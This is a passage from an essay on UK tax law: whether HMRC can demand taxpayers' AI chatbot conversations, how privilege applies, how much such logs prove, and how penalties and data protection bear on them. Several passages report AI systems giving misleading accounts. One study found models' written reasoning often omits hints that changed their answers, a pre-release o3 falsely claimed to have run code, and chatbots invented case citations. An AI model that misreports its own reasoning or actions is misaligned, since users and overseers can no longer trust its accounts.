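Official guidance is consistent with the tribunal's view. The October 2025 guidance for judges advises them to treat anything they type into a public chatbot as "published to all the world". DLA Piper (2026) quotes this guidance and expects a judge to start from a similar position in a privilege dispute, but considers the loss of privilege a matter of fact and degree. Uploading a whole letter is riskier than mentioning it. The Law Society's guide, updated in September 2025, warns solicitors that generative AI creates data risks, some of which they may not fully understand.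 The Bar Council's November 2025 guidance urges barristers to be vigilant about sharing privileged material with these systems, according to Hodge Jones & Allen's *Paste Now, Regret Later?*.

Birss was more cautious, saying that public AI systems do not appear to be confidential but that there might be more to say about what happens to the information. Those details could matter a good deal, because English law lets people show privileged advice to someone in confidence without losing the privilege against everyone else. Putting advice into a consumer account does not look like a confidential disclosure if the operator may train on the text, have staff read it or pass it to others. Business accounts usually have better terms. Goodwin (2026) explains that the data generally remains the customer's and the provider does not use it to train models for others.

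A First-tier judge could well decide against the taxpayer if she used a free account on its standard settings. She would have the better argument if she used a business account that barred training and limited staff access. If the letter remained privileged, the chatbot's plain English version should be privileged too, since handing it over would reveal the advice.

A solicitor who puts the same letter into a closed business system puts the client's privilege at little risk. Birss found it hard to see how using a secure system could affect privilege, and compared using one to consulting a textbook. The tribunal's remark about closed tools supports his view.

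### Two American decisions

In February 2026, a federal judge in New York had to decide whether prosecutors could read a defendant's conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot. Bradley Heppner, a company executive charged with fraud, knew he was under investigation when he used Claude to write reports on his possible defence. He later gave the reports to his lawyers. The FBI seized about 31 of these documents when it arrested him.

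Rakoff (2026), in *United States of America v. Bradley Heppner*, held that Heppner's chats with Claude were not protected, because Claude was not a lawyer and Anthropic's privacy policy allowed the company to train on conversations and disclose them to others, including government authorities. Heppner had also used Claude on his own initiative, so he was not seeking legal advice from his lawyers, and sending them the results later could not make those results privileged. If he had typed in anything his lawyers had told him, he had waived privilege in that information. Rakoff left open whether the answer would differ if a lawyer had told Heppner to use Claude.

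Rakoff also ruled that the American protection for lawyers' preparatory work did not apply, because Heppner's lawyers had neither written the reports nor asked for them. An English court could easily decide differently. HSF Kramer notes that English litigation privilege does not require a lawyer to create or direct the work, and Heppner was preparing for a prosecution he expected. He would still have to show an English court that his conversations were confidential.

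A Michigan court reached the opposite result in Warner v Gilbarco, which Enyo Law describes. It protected material that a litigant without a lawyer had produced with ChatGPT, reasoning that AI programs are "tools, not persons". In American law, a litigant waives this protection by disclosing the material to an opponent or making it likely that an opponent will get it, and using a tool does neither. English litigation privilege depends on confidentiality, so a taxpayer could argue that ChatGPT is a tool but would still have to show that material shared with the company that runs it remained confidential.

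### Accountants, auditors and Copilot

Accountants have a narrower protection in place of privilege. Under paragraph 25, HMRC can't make a tax adviser hand over communications with a client, or with the client's other tax advisers, if the purpose was to give or obtain tax advice and the documents belong to the adviser. The protection applies only to a notice addressed to the adviser. HMRC can still demand the same advice from the client if it reasonably requires it (HMRC, *CH22300*).

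Suppose an accountant uses Copilot to prepare a client's tax return. She pastes in the client's email, asks whether some building work is deductible and has Copilot draft the figures. Her conversation with Copilot is not a communication with the client or another adviser, so most of it falls outside paragraph 25, although the passage containing the client's email is more likely to be covered.

Even that claim may fail because of paragraph 26. An accountant who helped a client prepare a document for HMRC must provide information that explains it, unless HMRC already has the information. If only the conversation explains how she reached the deduction, HMRC could obtain the relevant part through a third-party notice. It could not use this exception to get her advice on a different transaction. HMRC's *CH231200* tells officers to ask only for working papers that will help them understand the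 accounts or return, which should rule out a request for all her AI conversations about the client.

An auditor's use of Copilot fits the statute better. Paragraph 24 protects documents that an auditor owns and created for a statutory audit, whether or not they are communications. Paragraph 26 applies too, so an auditor who also prepared the company's tax return may have to explain that return.

An AI company might itself try to rely on paragraph 25. A tax adviser is "a person appointed to give advice" about someone else's tax, and "person" can include a company. Few people would say they had appointed OpenAI as their adviser by opening a ChatGPT account, particularly if its terms disclaim professional advice. A company that sells an AI tax adviser has a more plausible case. If it succeeded, the company could withhold its own log, but HMRC could still ask the customer for her copy.

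### Proposals for an AI privilege

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called for an "AI privilege" in 2025, when the New York Times was seeking ChatGPT users' conversations in its copyright case. He argued that talking to an AI should be like talking to a lawyer or a doctor. OpenAI would benefit from such a rule, which would spare it many disputes over its customers' data, but people do ask chatbots the questions they would ask those professionals.

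The law professor Ira Robbins argued against the idea in an article that Rakoff cites. In Robbins's view, every recognised privilege depends on a trusting human relationship, such as one with a licensed professional who owes duties to the client and faces discipline for breaking them. But the privilege exists for the client's benefit, and she needs candid advice whether or not her adviser has a licence. The licence does, however, make it easy to know who is covered. Parliament would have to decide which AI systems qualified, and a user might not know whether hers did.

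A privilege for every AI conversation would be much too broad for tax, because people now keep their books in these systems and a trader could shield all her accounting records from HMRC by discussing them with a chatbot. A narrower privilege could cover only requests for legal advice made to a secure service. Lawyers' privilege does not protect a client's existing invoices just because she sends them to her solicitor, and the same rule could apply to records shared with an AI service.

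Chambers, the publisher of legal directories, took Birss's speech as a hint that the law might change. Any change is more likely to come from Parliament than from the courts. In the 1980s the courts refused to extend common law privilege to patent agents, and Parliament then gave them a statutory privilege in the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988. A similar Act for AI that left out accountants would oddly give more protection to a taxpayer who asked a chatbot about a relief than to one who paid an accountant for the same answer.

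### Who removes the protected passages

The person who receives the notice first decides which passages are protected. She can remove those and must produce the rest. If HMRC thinks she has removed too much as health information, it can charge her a penalty for not complying. If she appeals, the tribunal decides whether she removed too much.

Privilege has its own procedure, with strict deadlines. HMRC's *CH22254* sets out how it works when HMRC sends a notice by post:

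1. The taxpayer sends HMRC a list of what she is withholding, within 20 working days of the date by which the notice required the documents.
2. HMRC has 20 working days from receiving the list to tell her which items it disputes.
3. She then has 20 working days to produce those items or apply to the tribunal.
4. The tribunal decides whether they are privileged.

For a chat, she could list the date of each message and describe it as, for example, a question about a solicitor's letter, without revealing the advice. If she misses the first deadline, HMRC can enforce the notice in the usual way, but she can still argue privilege in an appeal, according to HMRC's *CH230100*. If the dispute arises during an inspection of premises, HMRC has to make the application to the tribunal, according to its *ARTG7590*.

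HMRC may try to settle the matter informally before it sends a notice. An officer can offer to look at the material without taking notes, or to have someone outside the case team read it. A taxpayer who accepts should first get HMRC to agree in writing that she is not waiving privilege.

The procedure works less well when the notice goes to an AI company. The company cannot waive its customer's privilege, but it may not recognise a privileged passage, since a paragraph from a solicitor's letter looks much like the other text in a log. When HMRC sends the taxpayer its reasons for wanting the log, she should tell both the officer and the company which conversations contain legal advice.

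The exemptions also limit information notices and, through paragraph 28, inspections of premises under Schedule 36, but there is a gap because paragraph 28 does not mention a specialist's inspection of a computer under section 114. Privileged material is probably safe anyway, because the House of Lords held in Morgan Grenfell (2002), another tax case, that a statute overrides privilege only if it does so expressly or by necessary implication. Personal records do not have that common law protection. Parliament could close the gap by applying paragraph 19 to section 114 while it is still considering the Bill.

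## What a chat record can prove

The passages the landlord handed over about her flat could be evidence of how she calculated her £41,000 gain, what she knew when she sent the return, and how much care she took. Whether she owes more tax depends only on whether the figure is right, but a penalty depends on her knowledge and care. A chat record is usually good evidence of what a taxpayer typed and what the chatbot told her. It is poor evidence of what happened inside the AI model, but HMRC seldom needs to know that.

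### How the chatbot reached the figure

The conversation contains the landlord's figures and the chatbot's reply, which probably includes some working, such as "£246,000 − £182,000 − £6,000 − £17,000 = £41,000". The model carried out billions of multiplications and additions to write that line, turning her message into a reply one fragment of text at a time. An exported chat includes the stated working but not this internal computation, which nobody could follow by reading it.

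The stated working is normally all HMRC needs. It shows where the disputed £17,000 entered the calculation, and an officer can redo the subtraction and check each figure against the sale papers and invoices. The tax due doesn't depend on whether the model really subtracted the numbers in that order, just as it doesn't depend on how an accountant does sums in her head.

The working is less trustworthy as an account of what the model did. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), researchers at Anthropic traced the activity inside one of the company's models, Claude 3.5 Haiku, while it added 36 and 59. One part of the network estimated how big the answer was, another worked out that it must end in 5, and together they gave 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had done the sum, it instead described the school method of adding the units and carrying the one.

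A model's stated reasons can be just as misleading. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), another Anthropic team gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint at one answer. When the hint changed the model's choice, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in its written reasoning only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 39%. Newer models may do better, but an officer still can't tell from a transcript alone whether a stated reason was the real one. Many chatbots also show users only a summary of the model's reasoning, so an exported chat may not contain the full reasoning.

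Suppose the landlord had written that her brother, a builder, always counts a new kitchen as an improvement. The chatbot might give the same answer and justify it with a textbook definition, without mentioning the brother. Anyone reading only the answer would think the chatbot had reached it independently. Her message shows that she suggested the answer, although it can't prove that her suggestion caused it. An officer should therefore want the questions as well as the answers.

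A chat record can prove how a figure was calculated if the chatbot wrote a program and ran it. When the log contains the program, its inputs and the result, anyone can rerun the program and should get the same number. The officer should check that the log records an actual run, because models sometimes generate false claims of having run code. The research lab Transluce found in April 2025 that a pre-release version of OpenAI's o3 often did this, and invented details such as the laptop it had supposedly used.

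The log of the shopkeeper's bookkeeping agent could likewise be strong or weak evidence, depending on how the agent sorted payments. If it followed a written rule, such as treating every payment to a certain builder as repairs, the rule fully explains the £900 entry. If the model classified each payment separately, the log shows the classification and perhaps a reason, but that reason may have been written to fit the classification.

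### Why running the chatbot again proves less than checking a spreadsheet

An officer who doubts a spreadsheet can open it, read the formula and change a cell to see what happens. The formula gives the same result today as it did in January 2026, but a chatbot may give a different answer, even if HMRC uses its inspection power to type in the landlord's exact words.

The main reason is that chatbots choose their words partly at random. At each step the model gives every possible next fragment of text a probability, and the system picks one of the likely ones. If "improvement" has a 70% chance and "repair" 30%, about three in ten landlords who ask the identical question will be told "repair" instead of "improvement", and £4,080 of tax depends on the answer.

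An operator can turn this randomness off, but the same request can still produce different answers. Servers process many customers' requests together, and the number of requests affects the order in which the machine adds up its numbers. Because computers round as they go, a different order can give a slightly different total, which occasionally changes which word the model chooses. In September 2025, the company Thinking Machines Lab gave Qwen3-235B, a Chinese open model, the same request about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times with the randomness off, and got 80 different answers. After its engineers rewrote the software so that the number of requests no longer affected the order of addition, all 1,000 answers were identical.

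Exact repetition is therefore possible, but HMRC would need the original model, software and settings, and everything else the model received with the question. That can include hidden instructions from the operator, notes the chatbot had saved from the landlord's earlier conversations, and web pages it looked up that day. Operators often change models and instructions, and web pages change too.

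Repeating the question still has some value. If the same version of the chatbot calls the work an improvement 95 times out of 100, the landlord probably did not have to push it towards that answer. A specialist could also run a sample of payments several times through an agent that sorts thousands of them, to see whether it consistently makes the same mistake. That would be evidence of how the system tends to behave, but not of the answer a particular customer received.

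### How accurate AI tax calculations are

*TaxCalcBench* (2025) is one of the few tests to cover whole tax returns. The American company Column Tax built it from the cases it uses to check its tax software. Each model received everything a taxpayer would enter for a 2024 federal return and had to work out the return unaided. The researchers compared the most important lines of each return with the output of a conventional program, which gets every case right.

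The benchmark tested four models from Google and Anthropic at five settings for how long the model could think, with four runs at each. No model got a third of the 51 returns completely right. The models misread tax tables, made arithmetic mistakes and wrongly decided who qualified for reliefs. The benchmark also reports how often at least one run succeeded and how often all of them did. The distinction matters because a taxpayer normally asks once and has no correct answer to compare with.

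Those models are well over a year old. Today's best models are much better at long calculations and often run code for the arithmetic, so the scores are weak evidence of how a good chatbot would handle a tax return now. The landlord's sum was also far simpler than an American return.

*Language Models and Logic Programs for Trustworthy Tax Reasoning* (2025) tested a way to avoid relying on language models for arithmetic. In one version, a model received the tax statutes and the facts of a case and calculated the tax itself. In the other, it translated the case into a logic program, which separate software then ran. The researchers compared four pairs of models, each with one ordinary chat model and one trained to reason at length. Accuracy rose most when they supplied worked examples and statutes already translated into logic. This method would also suit a tax officer, who could read the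 program, run it again and check it for the model's mistakes.

Better arithmetic does not help if the model gets the law wrong. *TaxPraBen* (2026), a test of Chinese tax practice, found that models with limited knowledge may invent tax rules or give incorrect rates. The nearest UK test, run by Which? in 2025, covered consumer advice in general. It put 40 questions on money, law and other subjects to six AI tools, which scored between 55% and 71%. One question was how to invest a £25,000 annual allowance for an ISA, a tax-free savings account. The real allowance is £20,000, but neither ChatGPT nor Copilot corrected the figure.

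The ISA mistake resembles the one in the landlord's case, where the chatbot subtracted correctly but accepted £17,000 as a deduction without finding out what the builder had done. HMRC cannot use any of these averages to work out whether her gain was £41,000 or £58,000, because that depends on what work was done. The averages are more useful for judging whether she was sensible to rely on the chatbot.

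### Penalties and time limits

If HMRC is right about the repairs, the landlord owes the missing £4,080, with interest, whoever made the mistake. Professional Adviser's *Budget 26* (2026) reports that the October Budget left the headline rates of capital gains tax unchanged, so a sale today would probably lead to the same bill.

Schedule 24 to the Finance Act 2007 sets the penalty for an error in a return as a percentage of the tax lost. The percentage depends on the taxpayer's behaviour.

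| Behaviour | Maximum penalty | Maximum for the landlord | Minimum for the landlord | Last day to assess 2024/25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error despite reasonable care | None | None | None | 5 April 2029 |
| Careless | 30% | £1,224 | £612 | 5 April 2031 |
| Deliberate | 70% | £2,856 | £1,428 | 5 April 2045 |
| Deliberate and concealed | 100% | £4,080 | £2,040 | 5 April 2045 |

The minimum figures apply if she admits the error only after HMRC has started asking questions. If she had admitted it when she had no reason to think HMRC was about to find it, the penalty for a careless error could have been nil.

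HMRC sets the penalty within the range according to how much she tells the officer, how far she helps to work out the tax, and what access she gives to her records. If it gives her 80% of the possible reduction for a careless error, the penalty is 18% of the tax, or £734. Handing over the relevant part of her chat would count towards the reduction, even if it shows that she was careless.

The last column of the table gives the normal time limits of four, six and 20 years, which run from the end of the tax year. They hardly matter to the landlord, because HMRC opened its enquiry in time and can correct her return when the enquiry closes. They matter a great deal to someone whose return HMRC never checked, because an old chat showing that a seemingly careless error was deliberate gives HMRC another 14 years to collect the tax.

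These figures assume the landlord gets no relief for the £17,000 against her rent. If she paid for repairs in 2024/25 and forgot to deduct them from her rental income, she overpaid income tax for the same year, and the penalty rules take that into account. At a 40% income tax rate, the overpayment would be £6,800, more than the capital gains tax she missed. She may also owe a separate penalty for lateness, because UK residents normally have to report the sale of a let flat and pay the tax within 60 days of completion.

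### What the messages show about knowledge and care

HMRC has to show that an error was more likely than not careless or deliberate. Different versions of the landlord's conversation would lead to very different penalties.

| What the chat shows | Where it points |
|---|---|
| She describes the work accurately, asks whether it is a repair or an improvement, and checks the answer against GOV.UK | Reasonable care, with no penalty |
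| She gives the £17,000 without details and copies the chatbot's total into her return | Careless, up to £1,224 |
| The chatbot explains that replacing a kitchen like for like is a repair; she agrees that hers was, and deducts the cost anyway | Deliberate, up to £2,856 |
| She also has the chatbot write a false invoice for an extension and sends it to HMRC | Deliberate and concealed, up to £4,080 |

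*New taxpayer duty to correct errors in tax returns* (Craggs and Williams, 2026) explains that an error is generally deliberate only if the taxpayer knowingly gives HMRC inaccurate information and intends to mislead it. The Supreme Court applied a test of this kind in HMRC v Tooth (2021). Raymond Tooth's tax software would not accept a loss in the right box, so his advisers put it in a box for partnership losses and explained on the return what they had done. The Court held that the return contained no deliberate inaccuracy. By the same reasoning, it would be hard to accuse a landlord of misleading HMRC if she wrote on her return that she had deducted £17,000 for a kitchen and bathroom but wasn't sure it qualified.

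Messages about facts are usually stronger evidence of knowledge than messages about law. If the landlord wrote, "I already took this off my rent last year, can I use it again?", she knew she was claiming the same cost twice and would need a good explanation for deducting it again. If the chatbot gave her a paragraph on the difference between repairs and improvements, she may not have read it, or may have honestly thought her kitchen was an improvement.

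Questions show even less, because people ask what would happen if they left something out when they are curious, worried or checking a friend's claim. Someone who asks how to hide £17,000 from HMRC and then reports it has made no error. The question matters only if the return matches the dishonest option they asked about.

In Clynes v HMRC (2016), the First-tier Tribunal said an error may also be deliberate if a person knew she should find out the correct position and consciously chose not to. Suppose the chatbot had told the landlord that it could not classify the work without knowing whether the new units were better than the old ones, and she had replied, "Just take it off." HMRC could then argue for the deliberate penalty band, although a tribunal might well think she was only impatient.

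Many chatbots add a line advising the user to consult a professional. When the same line appears under every answer, it is weak evidence that the taxpayer ignored a warning, since most people stop noticing it. A warning about her own kitchen is much stronger evidence, especially if she replied to it.

The chat could also help the landlord. She might have corrected the purchase price when the chatbot misread it, asked whether she had forgotten any income, or included a cost that increased her tax. Such messages suggest that she was trying to get the figure right. They are more convincing than anything she says after HMRC opens its enquiry, because she wrote them before she had anything to defend. A conversation from December 2026 in which she carefully asks about repairs would help her very little, since by then she knew what HMRC suspected.

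A single conversation can give the wrong impression. The taxpayer might have telephoned HMRC, asked an accountant friend or continued in another chat that she later deleted. Her husband might have typed some of the messages from a shared account. She could also have edited the exported file.

### Whether relying on a chatbot is reasonable care

Seb Maley, of the tax insurer Qdos, warned in Ingham's article that "simply trusting a system to get things right won't be enough". He is right about the tax, but penalties depend on whether the person took reasonable care, and someone can take reasonable care and still make a mistake. No tribunal appears to have decided yet whether a taxpayer who followed a chatbot's answer took reasonable care.

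Tribunals judge taxpayers by what a prudent and reasonable person in their position would have done. They expect more of a finance director than of someone selling her first flat. HMRC takes the same approach in its guidance to officers. It accepts that people make mistakes, and says someone dealing with an unfamiliar transaction should find out the correct tax treatment or take suitable advice.

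The landlord's best precedent, Hanson v HMRC (2012), concerns a human adviser. An accountant had wrongly claimed capital gains tax relief for his client, Hanson. The First-tier Tribunal cancelled Hanson's penalty because he had reasonably relied on a reputable accountant for a technical point that he could not be expected to judge himself. A landlord who gives a chatbot all the facts and asks a clear question has done much of what Hanson did. HMRC could hardly object to the technology itself, because the government's own app uses a chatbot to answer the public's questions.

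HMRC would answer that Hanson had good reason to trust his accountant, who was qualified, knew his affairs and could be sued for bad advice. A general chatbot usually knows only what the user types, and its operator normally warns users that it can make mistakes. Taxpayers can also easily check its answers against HMRC's free guidance on repairs and improvements. A prudent person would want to check an answer more carefully the more money it saved them.

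HMRC has the better argument unless the landlord asked the chatbot a detailed question. Using a chatbot to subtract three numbers is no more careless than using a calculator, provided she looks at the result. But classifying the building work depends on facts that only she and the builder knew. In the original example, she mentioned spending £17,000 on the kitchen and bathroom, and the chatbot deducted it without any discussion of repairs. A tribunal would probably find that careless, but not seriously careless. If she had said that the builder replaced a laminate worktop with granite and added a second shower, and the chatbot had explained why that was an improvement, she would have a real chance of avoiding a penalty.

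The chatbot's accuracy should also matter, since it may be reasonable to rely on one that is right 98% of the time but careless to rely on one that is right 60% of the time. A taxpayer rarely knows how accurate her chatbot is, so a judge would have to ask what an ordinary user could have known in January 2026, when newspapers were reporting both that AI was improving fast and that it made things up.

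Some of those reports came from the tax tribunal. In Harber v HMRC (2023), Felicity Harber appealed against a penalty of about £3,265 for not telling HMRC about her gain from selling a property. She cited nine decisions, all invented by an AI system, in which taxpayers had succeeded with similar excuses. The tribunal accepted that she had not known they were fake, but rejected her appeal because her excuses were not good enough.

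The decision in Harber concerns what people put before a judge, so it is easy to misuse in an argument about tax returns. The taxpayer had not relied on AI to work out her tax, and her penalty had nothing to do with the invented cases. The decision bears on reasonable care only indirectly, by making it harder to say in later years that nobody knew chatbots could invent legal sources.

Later cases are similar. In Zzaman v HMRC (2025), about a tax charge on child benefit, a taxpayer who had used AI to write his case cited real decisions that did not support his points. The tribunal advised people to check what these tools produce. In HMRC v Gunnarsson (2025), the Upper Tribunal found that a man representing himself had cited decisions that did not exist. It did not consider him highly culpable, because he had no legal training and may not have understood that an AI system could make up a case.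 A landlord accused of carelessness could similarly ask to be judged by what an ordinary person understands about AI.

She would be in a better position if she had used an accountant who relied on the chatbot. Schedule 24 protects a taxpayer from a penalty for her agent's careless error if she took reasonable care herself. Choosing a competent accountant and giving him the invoice would normally be enough, and she would not have to supervise his use of AI. The rule does not cover a chatbot she uses directly, because its wording refers to a person acting on her behalf.

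### The duty to correct errors

A separate measure published with the July draft could make chats important long after someone has filed a return. HMRC's *Correction of errors* covers errors in returns that led to too little tax. It would require taxpayers who become aware of such an error to take reasonable steps to correct it, or to tell HMRC if they cannot correct it themselves. If they do neither, the law would treat the error as deliberate.

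The duty seems to have survived into the Finance Bill, since ICAEW lists a 19 November KPMG commentary on the duty among the analysis of the Bill. The duty should take effect on 1 April 2028, according to Financial News' *Draft HMRC rules would treat known tax errors left unfixed as deliberate* (2026).

If a taxpayer took reasonable care but later discovers an error and does not take reasonable steps to tell HMRC, Schedule 24 already treats the error as careless. The draft would treat it as deliberate, and would extend the rule to errors that were careless from the start. For £4,080 of tax, the maximum penalty would rise from £1,224 to £2,856, and HMRC would have 20 years to assess the tax. A person who forgot to tell HMRC about an error would face the same range of penalties as one who lied on the return. *Modernising the correction of errors* (2026), by the law firm Freshfields, calls the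 use of deliberate penalties in this way "seriously problematic".

Suppose HMRC had never opened an enquiry into the landlord's return. In May 2028 she asks a chatbot about a new kitchen in another flat, and it tells her replacing old units with similar ones is a repair. She asks whether she was wrong to deduct the £17,000 in 2024/25, and it says she probably was. The chat now records the minute she learned of the problem.

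She could no longer amend the return herself, because the 12 months HMRC normally allows for amendments after the filing date had ended on 31 January 2027. She would have to inform HMRC instead, perhaps through its online disclosure service. If she did so promptly, she would owe the tax but probably no penalty. If she closed the chat and did nothing, HMRC could use the chat to argue that the error had become deliberate.

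She might reply that she was never "aware" of an error, because all she had was a chatbot's opinion. The draft does not define awareness. According to HMRC's explanatory note on the measure, also headed *Clause 1*, the paragraph sets out what counts as becoming aware, but the paragraph states only that a correction notice from HMRC can make a taxpayer aware. JHA also asks when a taxpayer becomes aware, in *Proposal to create a statutory taxpayer obligation to correct errors* (2026). As Craggs and Williams point out, the draft does not distinguish a genuine error from an honest disagreement about the law. Such disagreements are common over whether a new kitchen is a repair or an improvement.

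A chatbot's doubts should not by themselves make a taxpayer aware of an error, since the chatbot may be mistaken. They would give her a reason to check, and if she checked and confirmed the error, she would find it difficult to deny being aware of it. A message such as "Oh no, it was definitely a repair" would nearly settle the matter. If the chatbot had pointed out that she typed £128,000 for a flat that cost £182,000, she would know of the error as soon as she looked at the contract.

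The duty applies only while HMRC can still correct the error. Suppose she found out in May 2029 instead. If she had taken reasonable care in January 2026, HMRC's four-year limit would have expired the month before, and she would have no duty to correct the error. If she had been careless, HMRC would still have nearly two years left, and the duty would apply. Her conversation from January 2026 could therefore determine whether she had to act on what she learned in 2029.

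People who use AI to check old returns would meet this problem most often. Chris, the taxpayer who uploads his accountant's work to ChatGPT to look for errors, is acting sensibly, but from April 2028 he would have to act on any error he confirmed that had left tax underpaid. HMRC estimates that 31% of Self Assessment returns contain errors that leave tax undeclared, according to Financial News, so a good chatbot would find many of them. ICAEW has asked HMRC to consider a minimum amount below which the duty would not apply, so that nobody spends more on correcting an error than the tax is worth.

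It is harder to say when a company becomes aware of an error. Tax Journal's *The new duty to correct tax return errors* says it is unclear whether the knowledge of advisers or employees counts. AI agents add to the difficulty, because an agent reconciling a company's accounts might record a double-counted invoice in a log that nobody opens for a year. The company could fairly argue that software isn't aware of anything on its behalf. That argument would be weaker if the company had set up the agent to find errors and its staff had decided not to read the results.

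Under the measure, HMRC could also send a correction notice if it had reason to suspect an error. The landlord's notice might name the £17,000 and give her a deadline to correct the return or explain why it was right. Under what Macfarlanes describe as a "notable carve-out", she would owe no penalty for carelessness if this was her first notice in six years and she corrected the error in time. That could save her up to £1,224.

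If she did not comply with the notice, the law would presume that the error was careless, and she would have to show that she had taken reasonable care. Normally, HMRC has to prove carelessness. Her original chat might then be her best evidence, and she would want to produce it herself. RSM UK's *Correcting tax errors* warns that taxpayers may also need to show when they learned of a problem and what they did about it. For someone who used a chatbot, a dated copy of the conversation and a short note of what she checked afterwards would show most of this.

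## Whether reading chats is a proportionate power

HMRC could probably justify reading the landlord's messages about her flat, but would struggle to justify reading everything she has ever typed into a chatbot. The difference is proportionality, the test UK courts use to decide whether a public body has interfered too much with someone's private life. The same test applies to the proposed law, and the new section 114 is harder to defend than Schedule 36.

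### How courts test an intrusion into private life

Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects private and family life, the home and correspondence. Under the Human Rights Act 1998, HMRC acts unlawfully if it breaches that right. The landlord's messages about her divorce and illness are clearly part of her private life. The European Court of Human Rights has applied Article 8 to business records too, so HMRC must be able to justify reading almost any chat.

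It needs a legal basis, and the law must be clear enough for people to foresee, with advice if necessary, how officials may use it. HMRC also needs one of the aims listed in Article 8. Collecting tax qualifies easily, because the list includes the country's economic well-being. Finally, the interference must be "necessary in a democratic society". In Bank Mellat v HM Treasury (2013), a case about sanctions on an Iranian bank, the Supreme Court broke proportionality down into four questions:

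1. Is the aim important enough to justify limiting the right?
2. Does the measure have a rational connection to the aim?
3. Could a less intrusive measure have been enough, without unacceptably compromising the aim?
4. Does the measure strike a fair balance between its benefits and the harm to the people it affects?

The landlord would have weak arguments on the first two questions. The third might help her if the builder could supply a detailed invoice, since HMRC would then need her messages less. On the fourth, a judge would weigh £4,080 of tax, and the general interest in correct returns, against the exposure of a few messages about a kitchen. If HMRC demanded the whole conversation, the tax at stake would be the same, but she would lose far more privacy and the officer would learn little more about the flat.

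She can make this argument in an ordinary appeal against a notice. The tribunal has to interpret Schedule 36 compatibly with Article 8 as far as it can, so it should not find that HMRC reasonably requires a chat if demanding it would be disproportionate. Challenging the Act itself is much harder. The High Court can declare an Act incompatible with the Convention, but the Act stays in force unless Parliament changes it. It is therefore better to put a safeguard in the Bill than to rely on a court to add one.

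### Rulings on tax authorities

HMRC's most useful precedent is Bernh Larsen Holding v Norway (2013). Norwegian tax inspectors asked a company for a copy of everything on a server that it shared with two other companies. The companies objected that the copy would include irrelevant files and employees' private correspondence. They lost at the European Court of Human Rights by five votes to two. The judges accepted that the inspectors did not have to rely on the companies to pick out the relevant files, particularly because the companies had chosen to mix their archives. They also gave weight to the safeguards. The tax office had agreed to keep the backup tape sealed while the companies complained, and would have to destroy its copy after the review.

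HMRC could compare that server to a chatbot account that holds both a trader's bookkeeping and messages about her daughter's illness. But the Court allowed Norway more latitude because the complainants were companies, and none of the employees had complained about their own correspondence. A trader objecting on her own behalf would have a stronger claim.

Critics of section 114 can cite a more recent case, Italgomme Pneumatici v Italy (2025). Italian tax officials and finance police had inspected several businesses' premises and examined or copied their records. Italian law allowed this but gave the officials almost unlimited discretion over when to inspect and what to look for. The businesses also had no prompt and effective way to have a court review the inspection. The Court found a breach of Article 8 and told Italy to change its law.

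A section 114 inspection has some of the same weaknesses, since HMRC needs no outside approval and the taxpayer has little chance to appeal. HMRC could reply that it may inspect only things connected with tax information it is entitled to require, and that the taxpayer can seek judicial review. But the first point is weakened because "relevant information" includes everything else in the same account. Judicial review is also expensive, and the taxpayer may not learn what the specialist read until afterwards.

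The case most comparable to a notice to an AI company is M.N. and Others v San Marino (2015). At the request of Italian prosecutors, a San Marino judge ordered banks to hand over clients' records. The European Court found a breach of Article 8 because a client who was not a suspect had no effective way to challenge the order. The landlord would be better placed, because she would normally receive HMRC's reasons and could seek judicial review.

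### What data protection law adds

The UK General Data Protection Regulation (UK GDPR) and the Data Protection Act 2018 apply whenever HMRC collects, stores or consults digital information about an identifiable person. HMRC does not need that person's consent, because it is carrying out a public task, but it must limit the data to what is necessary for the task (data minimisation) and keep it no longer than necessary. For information about health, religion and other sensitive subjects, it must meet an extra condition, usually substantial public interest.

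The 2018 Act's tax exemption lets HMRC refuse the landlord's request for a copy of everything it holds about her, to the extent that answering would be likely to prejudice the assessment or collection of tax. Another exemption lets an AI company hand over data when the law requires it to. But the tax exemption does not generally release HMRC from data minimisation, so an officer who needs ten messages about a flat should not collect a thousand about other things.

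The EU's Court of Justice applied these principles to a tax authority in SS v Valsts ieņēmumu dienests (2022). The Latvian tax authority had told a classified advertising site to supply car sellers' phone numbers and the cars' chassis numbers every month, with no end date. The Court held that the authority had to follow the GDPR and could demand the data only if it needed them for specific purposes, and only for as long as was strictly necessary. The ruling does not bind UK courts, because it came after the UK left the EU, but they may take it into account. The UK's rule on minimisation also comes from the GDPR.

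Minimisation is most useful to taxpayers when HMRC carries out a section 114 inspection. Looking at personal data counts as processing it, so a specialist who needlessly scrolls through conversations about a child's illness may break data protection law even if he copies nothing. This limit does not depend on the wording of section 114, but people usually enforce it by complaining to the regulator or suing after the specialist has read the messages.

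Chats also contain information about people who have nothing to do with the check. Tax Journal's *HMRC update privacy notice* reports HMRC as saying that it routinely examines business records that can contain employees' and customers' data. But a customer's name on an invoice is seldom sensitive, whereas the trader's chats may describe a neighbour's drinking. The same notice allows HMRC to use AI in tax work where the law permits. If software picked out the messages about tax, officers would read fewer of the others, but HMRC would still have to obtain the whole conversation first.

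### HMRC's case for the change

Article 8 would not prevent HMRC from modernising section 114, and the basic case for doing so is good. HMRC estimated in 2025 that £46.8 billion of tax, about 5% of what was due, went unpaid in 2023/24, and that small businesses accounted for 60% of it. Software now produces many of the figures in their returns. If an officer can see a total but not the rule that produced it, a wrong rule could go unnoticed for years in thousands of returns. ICAEW also welcomed modernisation in its response to the draft Bill, but wanted the information powers to be clearer.

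The argument for access is weaker for chats than for bookkeeping software. HMRC can find the 60% rule for phone bills only in the supplier's code, but it can check the landlord's subtraction against her papers. It has legitimate reasons to ask for a few passages, to see how she described the building work and look for signs of how careful she was, but these do not justify a general right to browse her account.

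HMRC's second argument, in *Clause 1*, is that existing safeguards continue to apply. Fiscari's *What are HMRC information powers*, a summary of HMRC guidance, describes safeguards that stop HMRC from interfering unreasonably with Article 8 rights. The argument is convincing for information notices, but much less so for section 114 inspections, to which few of those safeguards apply.

HMRC also says the reforms will help it meet international standards for exchanging information, as Ingham reported. These standards require a country to be able to obtain information foreseeably relevant to another country's taxes. In the explanatory notes, HMRC gives this reason for the clauses on cryptoasset businesses and on people who have died, but not for the one on section 114. The standards may justify extending time limits, but they hardly require HMRC to inspect "anything".

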